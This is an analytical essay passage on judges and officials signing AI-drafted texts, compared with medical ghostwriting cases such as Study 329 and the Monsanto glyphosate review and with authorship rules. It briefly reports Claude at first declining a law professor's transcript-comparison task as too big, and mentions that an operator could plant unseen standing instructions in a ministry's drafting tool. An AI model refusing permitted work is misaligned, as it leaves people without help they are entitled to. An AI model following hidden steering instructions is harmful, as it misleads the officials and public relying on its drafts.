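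Models follow instructions well. In *The Tool Followed My Instructions*, Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in Louisiana, describes building a tool to write bench memos, the briefing papers that judges read before a hearing. He told it to stay neutral and not to recommend a result, and its work looked to him like a serious research attorney's, with no obvious inventions. Then his law clerk came to him with a thought about the case, and Schlegel concluded that the tool had followed his instructions but the clerk had understood the assignment. This is one judge's anecdote, and he had forbidden the tool to offer the kind of opinion a clerk might volunteer. A model with looser instructions might have raised the same point.

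**Conversation.** Re thinks AI could improve deliberation because a judge can question a model at any hour, and a model can list ten objections to the judge's view that a shy clerk might hesitate to raise. But the judge has to start that conversation. A clerk who thinks the judge is wrong may object unprompted, or write a draft that resists the instruction, and the judge has to deal with it. Re expects this friction to shrink, partly because clerks will know that a model can carry out any order they question. Judges could restore some of it by telling a model to attack every draft, but they would have to want the criticism.

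Federal clerks have professional duties to keep the court's secrets and stay out of cases in which they have an interest, and they can be dismissed for breaching them. Any penalty for a model's breach has to fall on the judge, the court or the vendor. A model does avoid some ordinary conflicts of interest, because it has no spouse at one of the law firms and no future employer to please. But the company that built it may have cases before the same court and, unless the contract prevents it, access to confidential drafts.

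A clerk who is asked why a draft relies on one precedent and not another can describe reading both. A model will also answer, often fluently, but it generates the answer the same way it generated the draft, and the answer need not describe how the draft came about. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that society usually accepts judges' opinions because they represent a principled route from legal sources to a conclusion, and that experiments with models have shown that persuasive legal prose can exist without that route.

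This matters less if the judge is only asking about the law. A clerk's account of their own thinking can be wrong too, and a model's explanation may be a good argument that the judge can check against the precedents. But the judge has to do the checking, because the model's answer is not testimony that anyone has already done it. Judges normally rely on such testimony from a trusted clerk.

A clerk with odd views affects one judge for a year or two, but a model with a systematic error could affect every chambers that uses it, at once and in the same direction. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published a simulation in which ChatGPT and Claude each decided two major Supreme Court cases, on abortion and on race in university admissions. When the experimenters did not specify a method of interpreting the Constitution, both systems used the same one by default. Judges who also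 don't specify a method may all get that default without noticing that it was a choice.

The Supreme Court has already had a milder version of this problem. Since 1972 most justices have pooled their clerks to review the thousands of petitions asking the Court to take a case, so one clerk's memo serves several chambers. A few justices, including John Paul Stevens and later Samuel Alito, stayed out or withdrew. The clerks are also less varied than one might expect from their number, since they come mostly from a handful of elite law schools. Judges who use AI could keep some variety by using different models, or by forming a view before they consult one.

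A model is a reasonable substitute for a clerk in research and in carrying out clear instructions, but a poor one where the judge relies on the clerk's word that someone has read the file. The argument for letting judges sign clerks' drafts therefore covers AI drafts only if the judge, or a person who answers to the judge, reads the file.

### "Just a law clerk": Solove and Kerr

Legal scholars have also debated whether they may use AI as judges use clerks. In April 2026 the law professor Orin Kerr wanted to compare two transcripts of the 1807 treason trial of Aaron Burr, a former US vice president, to check an article he had written in 2021. *What To Do With AI-Generated Legal Scholarship* (Kerr, 2026) describes about thirty rounds of prompting Claude over several hours. Claude first declined the task as too big, then had trouble with page numbers. When it produced side-by-side screenshots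 of the transcripts, only about a third matched correctly at first. Kerr kept finding errors in spot checks and sending the work back. The final 22-page memo suggested that his article had been right.

He did not feel he could call himself the memo's author. "Even if I checked it, I didn't write it," he wrote. Naming Claude as co-author also seemed odd to him, and he wondered whether scholarship needs a new role of "prompter-director". He was inclined to use the memo as a private guide and do the work himself, as he does with memos from research assistants. If that took too long, he would post the memo with his own introduction and clearly label it as written by AI.

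Law professor Daniel Solove suggested that an AI is just like a law clerk. Judges put their names on opinions their clerks draft, so perhaps professors could put theirs on scholarship a model drafts. Kerr replied that judicial opinions and scholarship have different norms of authorship.

Kerr seems right about this. Scholars who put their names on an article claim credit for the research and writing, and universities hire and promote them on that basis. A judge's name on an opinion mainly identifies who decided the case and is answerable for it. Lawyers know that clerks draft opinions, so the signature does not mislead them about who chose the words. *Using Algorithmic Attribution Techniques* objects to the many unsigned opinions of American courts because, without a name, nobody appears accountable for the decision.

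The distinction helps judges who want to use AI, since it means they can honestly sign an opinion they did not write, but it does not establish Solove's premise that a model is like a clerk. Re explains that opinions must also meet a condition of their own. A court's decision carries full authority only if the court itself has given an adequate justification, and it is not enough that somebody else could supply one. Clerks and parties already write what he calls "ratified rationalizations", reasons that the judge endorses afterwards. Endorsement has value only if the judge has understood the reasons and might have rejected them. A judge who signs a model's reasons after one quick reading has done much less than Kerr, who spent hours testing a memo he never planned to sign.

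### Re's predictions, two years on

Re published his essay in December 2024, when models were much weaker, and assumed that they would improve. He began with Colin Birss, an English appeals judge who had asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise an area of law he already knew. Birss pasted the resulting paragraph into a judgment and called the tool "jolly useful". Re then worked out what would happen if good legal prose became almost free.

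Re's safest prediction was that opinions would become easier to write and more plentiful. Courts now dispose of many appeals in a line or two, and a model could attach an explanation to each. Re warned that the explanation might have nothing to do with the actual reason for the decision. So far, AI has most visibly made writing easier for litigants, as the rise in AI-written complaints shows. Judges have been slower to adopt it. Hardly any in the December 2025 survey reported using AI to draft court documents, though their staff may have done so more often.

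Re also expected AI to make opinions more varied and lively. Weak writers would gain most, and any judge could ask for wit, plain English or the manner of a famous predecessor. Software can already copy justices' styles, but that does not mean judges will ask for distinctive ones. Re cited a study in which people who wrote with an AI model produced more similar essays. The AI-text detectors that researchers have since run on parliamentary documents also suggest uniformity, because they rely on recognisable habits in model prose and would be of little use if officials routinely asked for distinctive voices. Variety is therefore likely only where judges make an effort to get it, and the shared default in the Lawfare simulation suggests that the same is true of legal method.

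Re's most important prediction for accountability is that opinions would become less deliberative. Judges sometimes change their minds because a planned opinion "will not write", meaning that they cannot set out the argument without it collapsing. A model can produce a plausible version of nearly any argument, so fewer bad ideas will fail at that stage. Re did not think this was inevitable, because a judge who asks for the best case on each side before deciding may think harder than before, while one who decides quickly and then asks the model for reasons will think less. He expected many judges to take the easier second path, and suggested rules to prevent it, such as barring judges from strong writing tools until they have engaged with the parties' opposing arguments. He also imagined requiring a tested AI tool to write a dissent for every opinion, with the dissent circulated before the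 court decides.

Evidence on this point is thin, because deliberation leaves little trace. The two federal orders that judges withdrew in 2025 show that a judge can sign an AI-assisted draft from staff without catching serious errors, but judges have also signed bad drafts from clerks. The council in Porto Alegre is a clearer example, though it predates the essay and concerns a legislature. Rosário used ChatGPT to skip the discussions in which somebody might have found a flaw.

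Re's last prediction was that some courts would refuse AI to protect the authority that comes from human authorship, much as people still admire chess grandmasters even though computers can beat them. The mixed policies on staff use in the 2025 survey show that judges are divided on this. A ban would keep a human drafter in the process and preserve most of what makes clerk drafting acceptable, but it would be hard to enforce because a clerk who broke it could ask the model to write in the judge's style.

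## Medical ghostwriting and the rules of scientific authorship

A judge's signature on a clerk's draft misleads few lawyers, but the bylines on some medical journal articles have misled readers. Drug companies hired firms to write articles about their products, then found academics willing to sign them. *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting* distinguishes guest authorship, in which people sign an article without having done enough to count as its authors, from ghostwriting, in which the article does not acknowledge whoever originally wrote it.

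An official who signs a model's draft after a quick glance looks much like the guest author of a ghostwritten medical article. Whether the signature is wrong for the same reasons depends on what was wrong with those articles. Lawsuits have made public an unusual amount about how companies produced them.

### How Wyeth and DesignWrite produced articles

Wyeth, an American drug company, sold Prempro, a pill for women after the menopause that combines oestrogen with a second hormone, a progestin. More than 14,000 people sued over breast cancers that developed in women taking it. PLoS Medicine, a medical journal, and The New York Times persuaded the court to release about 1,500 documents from the litigation. Fugh-Berman (2010), in *The Haunting of Medical Journals*, used them to reconstruct how Wyeth worked with DesignWrite, a firm that plans and writes medical publications. She had been a paid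 expert witness in the litigation, but her account consists largely of quotations from the companies' own emails and plans. The usual sequence was:

1. Wyeth's marketing department held monthly meetings on publication strategy, and the two companies settled the messages that articles should carry. In 2002 Wyeth's management asked for more favourable publications, at a rate of at least one study a month.
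2. DesignWrite's staff wrote a first draft and sent it to Wyeth.
3. DesignWrite worked Wyeth's comments into a second draft.
4. Once Wyeth had approved that draft, DesignWrite sent it to the academic who was to be the author, and put any comments from the academic into a third.
5. DesignWrite helped to submit the article to a journal and wrote replies to the reviewers' criticisms.

DesignWrite charged $20,000 for a review article in 1997 and later $25,000. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that the academics received money for signing.

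A 2003 article on breast cancer shows how much the companies could settle in advance. Notes from a planning meeting in 2000 list John Eden as the suggested author of a paper questioning whether progestins cause the disease. DesignWrite's writer then received a list of points to make, including reasons why progestins might not be to blame. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, established that hormone therapy raised the risk of breast cancer and stroke and did not prevent heart disease. The article came out under Eden's name the following year and stated that research into biological mechanisms had given no basis for implicating progestin.

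Some academics did more than sign their names. Sandra Leiblum, who was to co-author an article on sexuality after the menopause, asked DesignWrite whether she would be more of an editor than a writer. The supervisor of the firm's writers had told her "we become your postdocs!" and that she would have complete editorial control. Leiblum found many factual errors and too much emphasis on hormones in the draft, and she refused to be an author until the firm made her numerous changes. Another academic tried unsuccessfully to have the ghostwriter named as a co-author.

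In general, though, DesignWrite and Wyeth accepted revisions only if they preserved the marketing message. At a 2002 meeting, planners agreed that an author could shorten a paper on bone loss as long as it still presented hormone therapy as the most cost-effective prevention. Wyeth also kept the original drafts for reuse. When somebody asked whether the company could reuse papers it had already commissioned, Wyeth employee Gerald Burr advised giving new authors the draft from before the previous author's changes, because "Wyeth owns Karen's draft, not the final publication."

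Readers sometimes received only partial disclosure. Wyeth paid about $413,000 for an expert meeting on breast cancer, a journal supplement based on it, and the supplement's accreditation as training for doctors. The outline for one article described the research linking hormones to breast cancer as "not consistent or uniform", and the published version described a "pattern of inconsistency". The supplement went to 128,000 physicians. It acknowledged a grant from Wyeth and stated that the opinions were the authors' own. It did not mention DesignWrite, which had received $25,000 per article, so doctors could not find out who had written the articles or chosen what they would argue.

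### Study 329

Unlike Wyeth's reviews, which were mostly opinion about other people's research, Study 329 was a clinical trial, so somebody had to be able to answer for its data. SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline, ran it to test the antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil) on adolescents. The drug did no better than a placebo on either of the trial's two primary outcomes, the measures meant to show whether it worked. Yet a 2001 journal article under the names of the psychiatrist Martin Keller and 21 others concluded that paroxetine was effective and safe for this age group.

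McHenry and Jureidini (2008), in *Industry-Sponsored Ghostwriting in Clinical Trial Reporting*, examined sworn testimony and about 10,000 pages of company documents. Both had worked for the law firm that got the documents released. SmithKline Beecham had hired a medical publishing firm for $17,250 to prepare the article, and Sally Laden, an editor there, testified that she wrote the first draft before she had spoken to Keller. Keller testified that the ideas were his and that Laden typed the words they had discussed. The draft's title page listed Laden as having prepared it for a manager at SmithKline Beecham. The submitted version omitted this line, and the published article credited her only with "editorial assistance".

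The company's report on the trial was more than 1,400 pages long, and Laden worked from a synopsis. The report had two primary outcomes, but her draft listed eight, and paroxetine beat the placebo on four of them. When lawyers asked her why the draft listed eight, she said she did not know. A company statistician objected that the list would mislead readers, but the next drafts only changed the label from "primary" to "depression related". The real primary outcomes returned during peer review, in a form that McHenry and Jureidini still consider deceptive. They could not establish who was responsible for the distortions.

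The named authors could not easily have caught any of this. Keller and some colleagues had proposed the trial and helped to plan it, but under the contract the company owned the data and had to approve any publication. At least ten of the 22 authors contributed nothing recognisable to the article's content. Some of the firmest objections came from the company's own staff. The statistician objected, and so did a manager, who complained that the draft played down serious side effects and wrote a paragraph to correct this, which somebody later softened.

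In 2015 a team including Jureidini published *Restoring Study 329*, a reanalysis of the primary data. It reports that scores on a standard depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo, a difference well within the range of chance. It also reports that suicidal thoughts and behaviour increased in the paroxetine group. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included taking part in a misleading journal article. The journal that published the original paper attached no warning to it until 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* reports that a court dismissed the suit in March 2026, while the journal's review was still open.

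### The glyphosate review

Explaining what was wrong with a ghostwritten paper is harder if its conclusions may be right. In 2000 *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, none of whom worked for the chemical company Monsanto. They concluded that Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, whose active ingredient is glyphosate, posed no health risk to people. Researchers have cited the review 614 times.

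In 2015 a Monsanto scientist, William Heydens, suggested saving money on a new paper by having company staff write it, while outside scientists would "edit & sign their names so to speak". He reminded colleagues that they had handled a 2000 review of Roundup's safety that way. Lawyers for cancer patients made the email public in 2017. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes another email, written soon after the review appeared. Its sender celebrated a publication "by independent experts" and then thanked seven Monsanto employees for three years of work, including writing and "relationship building with the papers' authors".

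The journal retracted the review in late 2025, after two researchers formally asked it to. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) quotes the editor, Martin van den Berg, as saying that he had received no earlier complaint. In the retraction notice, he cited the apparent role of Monsanto employees as unnamed co-writers and criticised the review for basing its conclusion about cancer solely on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other studies existed. By then Kroes and Munro were dead, and Williams did not reply to the journal. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, points out that the review's acknowledgments thanked Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions" to some of the work.

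In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues called in July 2026 for the journal to reinstate the paper. They argue that nobody has shown a scientific flaw in it, that the authors had disclosed the limits on their access to data, and that later expert panels with all the data reached similar conclusions. They consider retracting a sound paper censorship. Two signatories have a stake in how ghostwriting claims are judged. Helmut Greim is lead author of one of two other glyphosate papers that the publisher Taylor & Francis is investigating, and another signatory is the current editor of the journal that published both. According to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026), the two papers' authors who have commented stand by them, and one expressly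 denies ghostwriting.

The science is in dispute. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, while the US Environmental Protection Agency considers it unlikely to cause cancer in people. But even if the review was right, an outside review adds to the company's own assessment only if outsiders did the assessing. Monsanto already believed its product was safe. The paper added the appearance that three independent toxicologists had examined the evidence and agreed.

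### What was wrong with the papers

The cases involve three wrongs that can occur separately. An undisclosed interest shaped the content, the article gained credibility from the names of people who had not done the work, and nobody named on it could answer for the data.

Leiblum insisted on real changes, so her name was not simply borrowed, but Wyeth still paid for the article and had a say in its message. Even if the defenders of the glyphosate review are right about the science, the borrowed reputation remains a problem. Honestly crediting Laden and the company in Study 329 would have removed much of the deception, but the ten psychiatrists still could not have explained data they had not analysed.

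Having somebody else write the words is not itself one of these wrongs. *Ghost Managed Medicine*, a study of the industry, goes further and describes guest authors and ghostwriters as a distraction from the people who draw up companies' publication plans, which set what messages about a drug appear in journals and when. Anyone comparing medical ghostwriting with AI drafting should therefore ask who set the draft's aims as well as who, or what, wrote it.

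### The four authorship criteria

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a group whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has rules on who may sign a paper. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* asks every author to meet four criteria:

1. **Contribution.** The person contributed substantially to the design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data.
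2. **Drafting or review.** The person drafted the text or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
3. **Approval.** The person approved the final version.
4. **Accountability.** The person agreed to answer for all aspects of the work, and to make sure that somebody investigates and resolves any questions about its accuracy or integrity.

People who meet only some of these belong in the acknowledgments.

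These rules let an author critically review an article instead of drafting it. Academics may therefore sign an article that a hired writer drafted, provided that they meet all four criteria and acknowledge the writer. The ten people named as authors on the Study 329 article who contributed nothing recognisable to it would struggle to meet the criterion on drafting or review. Laden, who testified that she had helped to interpret the data, had a better claim to authorship than they did. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* notes that some journals list whoever wrote the first draft as an author, because that draft is the intellectual framework for every revision, while others put professional writers in the acknowledgments.

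A paper can have 22 authors, none of whom is responsible for all of it. Some journals, including The BMJ, therefore ask for a guarantor who accepts responsibility for the entire work, had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish. No academic on Study 329 could have filled this role, because the company could veto publication.

### Why a model cannot be an author

The committee also bars chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January with a separate section. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* tells authors not to list or cite AI as an author, and holds people responsible for checking whatever it generates. Authors, reviewers and editors should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose, but this rule depends on their willingness to admit using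 one.

Other science publishers and editors have taken similar positions. The European Association of Science Editors' *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024) strongly advises against AI co-authors. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* requires a published statement of which elements AI generated. Springer does not accept large language models (LLMs) as authors because authorship carries an accountability that "cannot be effectively applied to LLMs", according to the policy reproduced in *Top 100 Publishers' Author Guidelines on Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

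A model can meet the parts of the standard that concern drafting and reviewing, and it may contribute a good deal to the analysis. Approval makes less sense, because a model will state its approval of the final version if a user asks, and that statement commits nobody to anything. A model cannot be accountable at all. If a reader finds an error three years later, the journal cannot ask the model to reopen its files, and the vendor may have withdrawn that version. A better model would make fewer errors but would still fail this criterion.

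Human authors can also fail the accountability criterion. When van den Berg looked for somebody to answer for the glyphosate review, two of its three authors were dead and the third, Williams, did not respond. But the medical college that employed Williams had investigated him in 2017 and found no evidence that he had broken its rule against signing ghostwritten papers. Although the criterion cannot guarantee an answer, it identifies a person whom an editor or employer can question.

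This difference limits what disclosure can achieve. A journal can name a human ghostwriter, who can share responsibility as an author if they meet the criteria. Naming a model helps readers understand how the text was produced, but it adds nobody who can answer for the result, so the human signers are fully responsible, however small their share of the work.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

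Medical ghostwriting offers an argument against official use of AI, but each part of the comparison holds only for some official documents. In ghostwriting, someone with an interest in the product supplied the text, readers thought it was the work of the academic who signed it, and the academic could not vouch for it. A minister who signs a regulation written by a model may seem to be doing what those academics did.

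DesignWrite's client, Wyeth, had an interest in getting particular claims into print. The maker of a general-purpose model has no such interest in a regulation on handrails that an official uses the model to draft. The comparison is much closer if a ministry uses the model to draft rules on the liability of AI companies, because the maker would then have a stake in the text, whether or not it had influenced it. An operator, such as a contractor that sets up a ministry's drafting tool, could also add standing instructions that officials never see. Those instructions would resemble a publication plan because they could steer every document the ministry drafted. A lobbyist who gives a legislator an AI-written bill is ghostwriting, just as if the lobbyist had written it without AI.

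A draft can be biased even when no client commissioned it. Researchers, policymakers and Wikipedia articles kept citing the glyphosate review uncritically after the Monsanto emails became public in 2017. A model trained on such texts could repeat the review's conclusion in a draft pesticide regulation. The company's influence would then reach the regulation even though nobody drafting it intended this. Such a mistake calls for checking the sources, but unlike medical ghostwriting, it does not involve deceiving readers.

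*Ghostwriting* (2009), an editorial in PLoS Medicine, states that readers expect the academics named on a paper to have done the work and written it up. DesignWrite used this expectation to sell its services, telling Wyeth that doctors relied heavily on journal articles for credible information about products. Few people expect a minister to have written a regulation alone, so the minister's signature doesn't give it the credibility that a scholar's name gives a paper.

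Even readers who know that ministers don't write regulations assume that somebody with relevant knowledge worked on the text, and an AI draft can make that assumption false. The comparison with ghostwriting is closer when a document depends on a particular person's judgement. If a ministry justifies a pesticide rule with a report by a named toxicologist, and a model wrote the report with little input from her, readers have the same complaint as the doctors who trusted the names on Wyeth's papers.

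The academics on Study 329 did not control the data, so their contract accounts for some of what they did not know. Officials usually have the whole file, so if they cannot vouch for an AI draft, either they did not look or there was too much to read. An official who relies on a model's summary of 4,000 public comments is in much the same position as Laden, who worked from a synopsis of a 1,400-page report, except that the official can open the file and check a sample.

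The comparison with medical ghostwriting is therefore strongest when the model's supplier has a stake in the text or the signer cannot explain it. It is weak for a routine regulation that officials have checked against their own evidence.

### Would a minister count as an author?

Suppose officials give a model a policy and some accident figures, and it writes both a regulation limiting electric scooters to 20 kilometres per hour and the document explaining it. The transport minister then signs the regulation. The four authorship criteria show what that signature can and cannot mean.

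The contribution criterion fits public office badly. The minister may have chosen the speed limit personally, but many regulations begin with officials and reach the minister nearly finished. The ICMJE excludes from authorship people who only obtained funding or provided general supervision, and much of what ministers do fits that description. A journal would move such a person to the acknowledgments, but a government cannot do the same with a minister, because the regulation gets its force from the minister's office.

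The drafting criterion fits no better, since nobody expects ministers to write regulations. It is reasonable to require critical review, but not always from the minister. A minister who signs hundreds of regulations could ask why a limit is 20 and not 25, and who is exempt, but could not check every definition, which officials and government lawyers can do. In science each author has to meet all four criteria, whereas a department can divide them among several people.

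Approval fits exactly, since it is what the signature does, whether or not the minister has read the text.

Accountability is the authorship requirement that fits public office best, and in one respect public office meets it better than science does. Kroes and Munro could not answer for their review after they died, but when a minister leaves, the successor takes over the regulation, has to defend it and can change it. However, the successor may never have discussed the speed limit with anyone, and will depend on the department's staff and records for an explanation.

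A minister therefore resembles a guarantor more than an author. The minister accepts responsibility for the whole regulation, has access to the file and controls the decision to issue it, without claiming to have done the work. The ICMJE also expects authors to be able to say which co-authors are responsible for each part, and this rule would suit a ministry. The transport minister should be able to name the official who checked the accident figures and the lawyer who checked the exemptions. If the department can say only that the model supplied the figures, the regulation may still be valid, but the department cannot explain its numbers, just as even the writer of the Study 329 draft could not explain its eight outcomes.

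## Which parts of the reasoning an official must do in person

A minister can vouch for a regulation because someone else in the department has thought it through. If a model wrote the reasons, perhaps nobody has done that thinking. How much this matters depends partly on what people learn about a decision by writing the reasons for it.

### Writing as a test of a decision

Re's remark that some opinions "will not write" describes a common experience. Suppose a judge plans to rule for a tenant whose rent arrived five days late because of a bank's mistake. To justify the ruling, she needs a legal rule that excuses the delay. While looking for one, she notices that the lease makes the tenant responsible for bank errors and that a higher court rejected the same excuse last year. She then has to find another ground or change her mind.

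If she asks a model for an opinion in the tenant's favour, it may not stop at that point. It could write that courts are reluctant to let people lose their homes over trivial defaults, cite real cases and move on to the order. If she only edits this draft, she will check that the cases exist and the dates are right. The draft doesn't mention the clause about bank errors, so nothing prompts her to look for it.

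The argument from deliberation generalises from such cases:

1. Some conclusions that seem right turn out to have no adequate justification.
2. People often discover this while composing the justification, because they have to supply every step.
3. People who edit a finished justification are less likely to discover it, because a missing step is hard to notice in fluent text.
4. So officials who only edit will adopt some decisions that they would have dropped if they had written the reasons.

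The second premise is weaker than it looks, because people can also write good reasons for a decision they made on bad grounds. *Judge AI* repeats an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experimenters varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy was legally irrelevant, but it influenced the judges. It did not influence law students or GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which followed precedent. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who ran the original experiment, reported in 2016 that the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's character. Writing these reasons showed the judges that they could justify their decisions legally, but it did not make them notice the influence of sympathy.

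The argument is compatible with using clerks' drafts, because a clerk who drafts the tenant's opinion also has to find a rule and can tell the judge if there isn't one. It requires only that someone who answers to the official try to work out the reasons.

If the judge gives a model the lease and asks how the landlord would attack her ruling, the model may find the clause faster than she would. This fits Re's point that it matters whether a judge consults the model before or after deciding. The argument from deliberation is therefore a good objection to asking a model for reasons after the decision, but not to asking it for criticism beforehand.

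### Avery's "hard" problem

Some scholars think that AI drafting would be a problem even if the drafts had no gaps. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, calls accuracy, bias and transparency "easy" problems because people can at least imagine how to solve them. The hard problem is whether law that AI writes or substantially shapes can have the same legitimacy as law that people make. Avery leaves the question open and collects the arguments for answering no.

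The argument from essential deliberation draws on a tradition from Aristotle to Jürgen Habermas, and on the law professor Frank Pasquale. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Law has authority partly because people make it by reasoning with one another and giving one another reasons.
2. Taking part in this means listening to others, weighing what they say and answering for the result.
3. A model can produce text that looks like reasons, but it cannot do these things.
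4. So a text that a model produces lacks part of law's authority, even if a person could have written the same words.

Avery gives the example of a woman contesting a fine in a small-claims court. An AI system might process her statement, apply the rules perfectly and send her a correct decision. But in offering her a hearing, the court also promises that a person will listen to her, explain how they judged her arguments and take responsibility for the decision.

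This is a strong objection to letting a model decide her case. It is much weaker if a judge hears her, rejects her argument for his own reasons and has a model turn his notes into prose, because she has then received everything the hearing promised. The first premise also applies to more than AI drafting. If deliberation is a condition of law's authority, one-line appeal rulings and statutes that legislators passed unread lack authority too. If it is an ideal that institutions meet to different degrees, AI drafting may move them further from it, but there is no point at which the text stops being law.

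The argument from a first-person deficit relies mainly on the legal scholar Joshua Davis:

1. Legal rules sometimes run out, and the judge then has to make a moral judgement.
2. Moral judgement requires a point of view from which someone can accept reasons as their own, be persuaded and take the blame.
3. Models process symbols without having such a point of view.
4. So a model cannot make the judgements that hard cases require.

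Avery supports the third premise with John Searle's thought experiment about a man in a sealed room who answers questions in Chinese by following an English rulebook, without understanding a word. Philosophers still disagree about what this proves. Daniel Dennett suggested that human consciousness may itself be a kind of illusion, and Avery acknowledges that AI might be conscious without anyone realising it. The dispute matters less when AI drafts an opinion than when it decides a case, because the judge who signs the opinion has a point of view. For drafting, the argument shows only that the judge must use that point of view. At step 5 of the scale of AI assistance, where the model writes the reasons, the judge may not have done so.

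Avery's third kind of support comes from his earlier survey experiments, in which participants read about a court ruling on the use of a public park. They all read the same text, but some learned that the court had worked without AI, others that it had used AI for research, and others that AI had done both the research and the drafting. Participants who learned that AI had done both gave the ruling markedly lower scores for moral authority, power to shape people's moral beliefs and connection to social norms. Using AI only for research also lowered the scores, but by less. A version about legislation had similar results.

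Avery uses these findings to answer the objection that AI is only a tool like a clerk, since even a subordinate role for AI reduced the law's standing. The findings support his theory less well than he suggests. Under the deliberation argument, a judge who uses AI to find cases and then reasons alone has given up nothing essential, yet participants rated that ruling lower too. They may have distrusted AI itself. Avery concedes that the studies are few, rely on surveys and have modest samples. The studies also measure how people react to being told about AI, and those reactions could change as people get used to it.

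### How a ready-made draft affects its user

The case for doing some reasoning in person is stronger if a draft changes the mind of the person who edits it. This could happen through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or idea one meets, even if it is irrelevant.

Lawyers are susceptible to anchoring. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a 2006 experiment by Birte Englich and colleagues, in which experienced legal professionals rolled a pair of dice before choosing a sentence for shoplifting. Their sentences moved towards the number they had rolled. But a sentence is a number and easy to shift, so the experiment does not show that a draft would change a judge's view of who should win.

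Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores, which estimate from facts such as age and criminal record whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. They conclude that the scores have at most modestly affected bail and sentencing decisions, and that judges frequently override them. The review excludes tools that write documents, which matters because a judge given a risk score still has to decide and explain the decision, but could just sign a finished opinion.

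Ordinary writers tend to accept such drafts, even when asked to correct them. For *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on three political propositions each. A model then wrote a paragraph for them from a rating of how far they agreed, from their bullet points or from a paragraph of their own. The researchers asked them to edit the result until it reflected their opinion, but they edited only 23% of the paragraphs, and the median edit left about 96% of the text unchanged. The editing rate was below 30% for all three kinds of input, even when the model had only their rating and had to invent the argument, as at step 5. Some paragraphs may have needed no changes, and nobody's rights depended on them.

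Suggestions can also change what people think. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI assistant that favoured one side. The assistant's slant affected what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation: people writing with an opinionated assistant stopped searching their own memories for ideas and began judging and developing the ones it suggested. A judge could do the same with a draft opinion, though she would know the case far better than most people know the effects of social media.

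*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI tool with Colorado staff who decide unemployment benefit claims. The tool suggested topics to follow up and drafted questions for the claimant or employer, which staff could edit. Using real past claims, quality reviewers compared the work of the model alone, staff with the model and staff without it. Staff rated the tool highly, and its questions were better than those in the historical files. But staff who worked without it in the trial did just as well, and as quickly, as those who used it. Officials' satisfaction with a tool is therefore poor evidence that it has improved their reasoning. The tool may also have reduced differences between staff, which is fairer to claimants but means that any gap in its questions affects more claims.

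The larger trial, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. One group received JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and case law, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT used it four times as much as those who had it with the general course. In a district with the median share of judges trained to use it, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly. A detector classified more of the text in the treated judges' opinions as AI-written, but the opinions' quality scores stayed the same or rose slightly.

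These results are evidence against the prediction that AI drafting will quickly make rulings worse, but they don't settle whether judges thought less. A ruling can be readable and go unappealed even if the judge would have decided differently after writing the reasons themselves, and a losing party who can't afford to appeal won't. Specific training also moved judges towards improving and summarising text and away from generating whole documents, so the trial may partly show the benefits of staying low on the scale.

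### The duty to give reasons

American administrative law has long dealt with officials who sign reasons that their staff wrote. Its main rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had barred a company's managers from profiting from shares they bought during its reorganisation, but the court decisions it relied on did not support the order. The government's lawyers offered better grounds in court, and the Supreme Court refused to uphold the order on them because the Commission had not relied on them itself. The Commission reconsidered and reached the same result for its own reasons, which the Court upheld in 1947.

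The Court applied the rule to car safety in *State Farm* (1983). The Transportation Department's safety agency had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because carmakers were planning to fit belts that people could easily detach. The agency never explained why it did not simply require airbags. The Court set the decision aside and again refused to consider reasons the agency's lawyers supplied afterwards.

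*Chenery* bars an agency from justifying a decision with reasons it gives only afterward. It does not forbid the agency to use a model. Staff draft most agencies' reasons, and a text becomes the agency's own when the responsible official adopts it. If an agency adopts a model's draft that gives a bad reason for a good rule, it cannot defend the rule in court with a better reason and has to start again.

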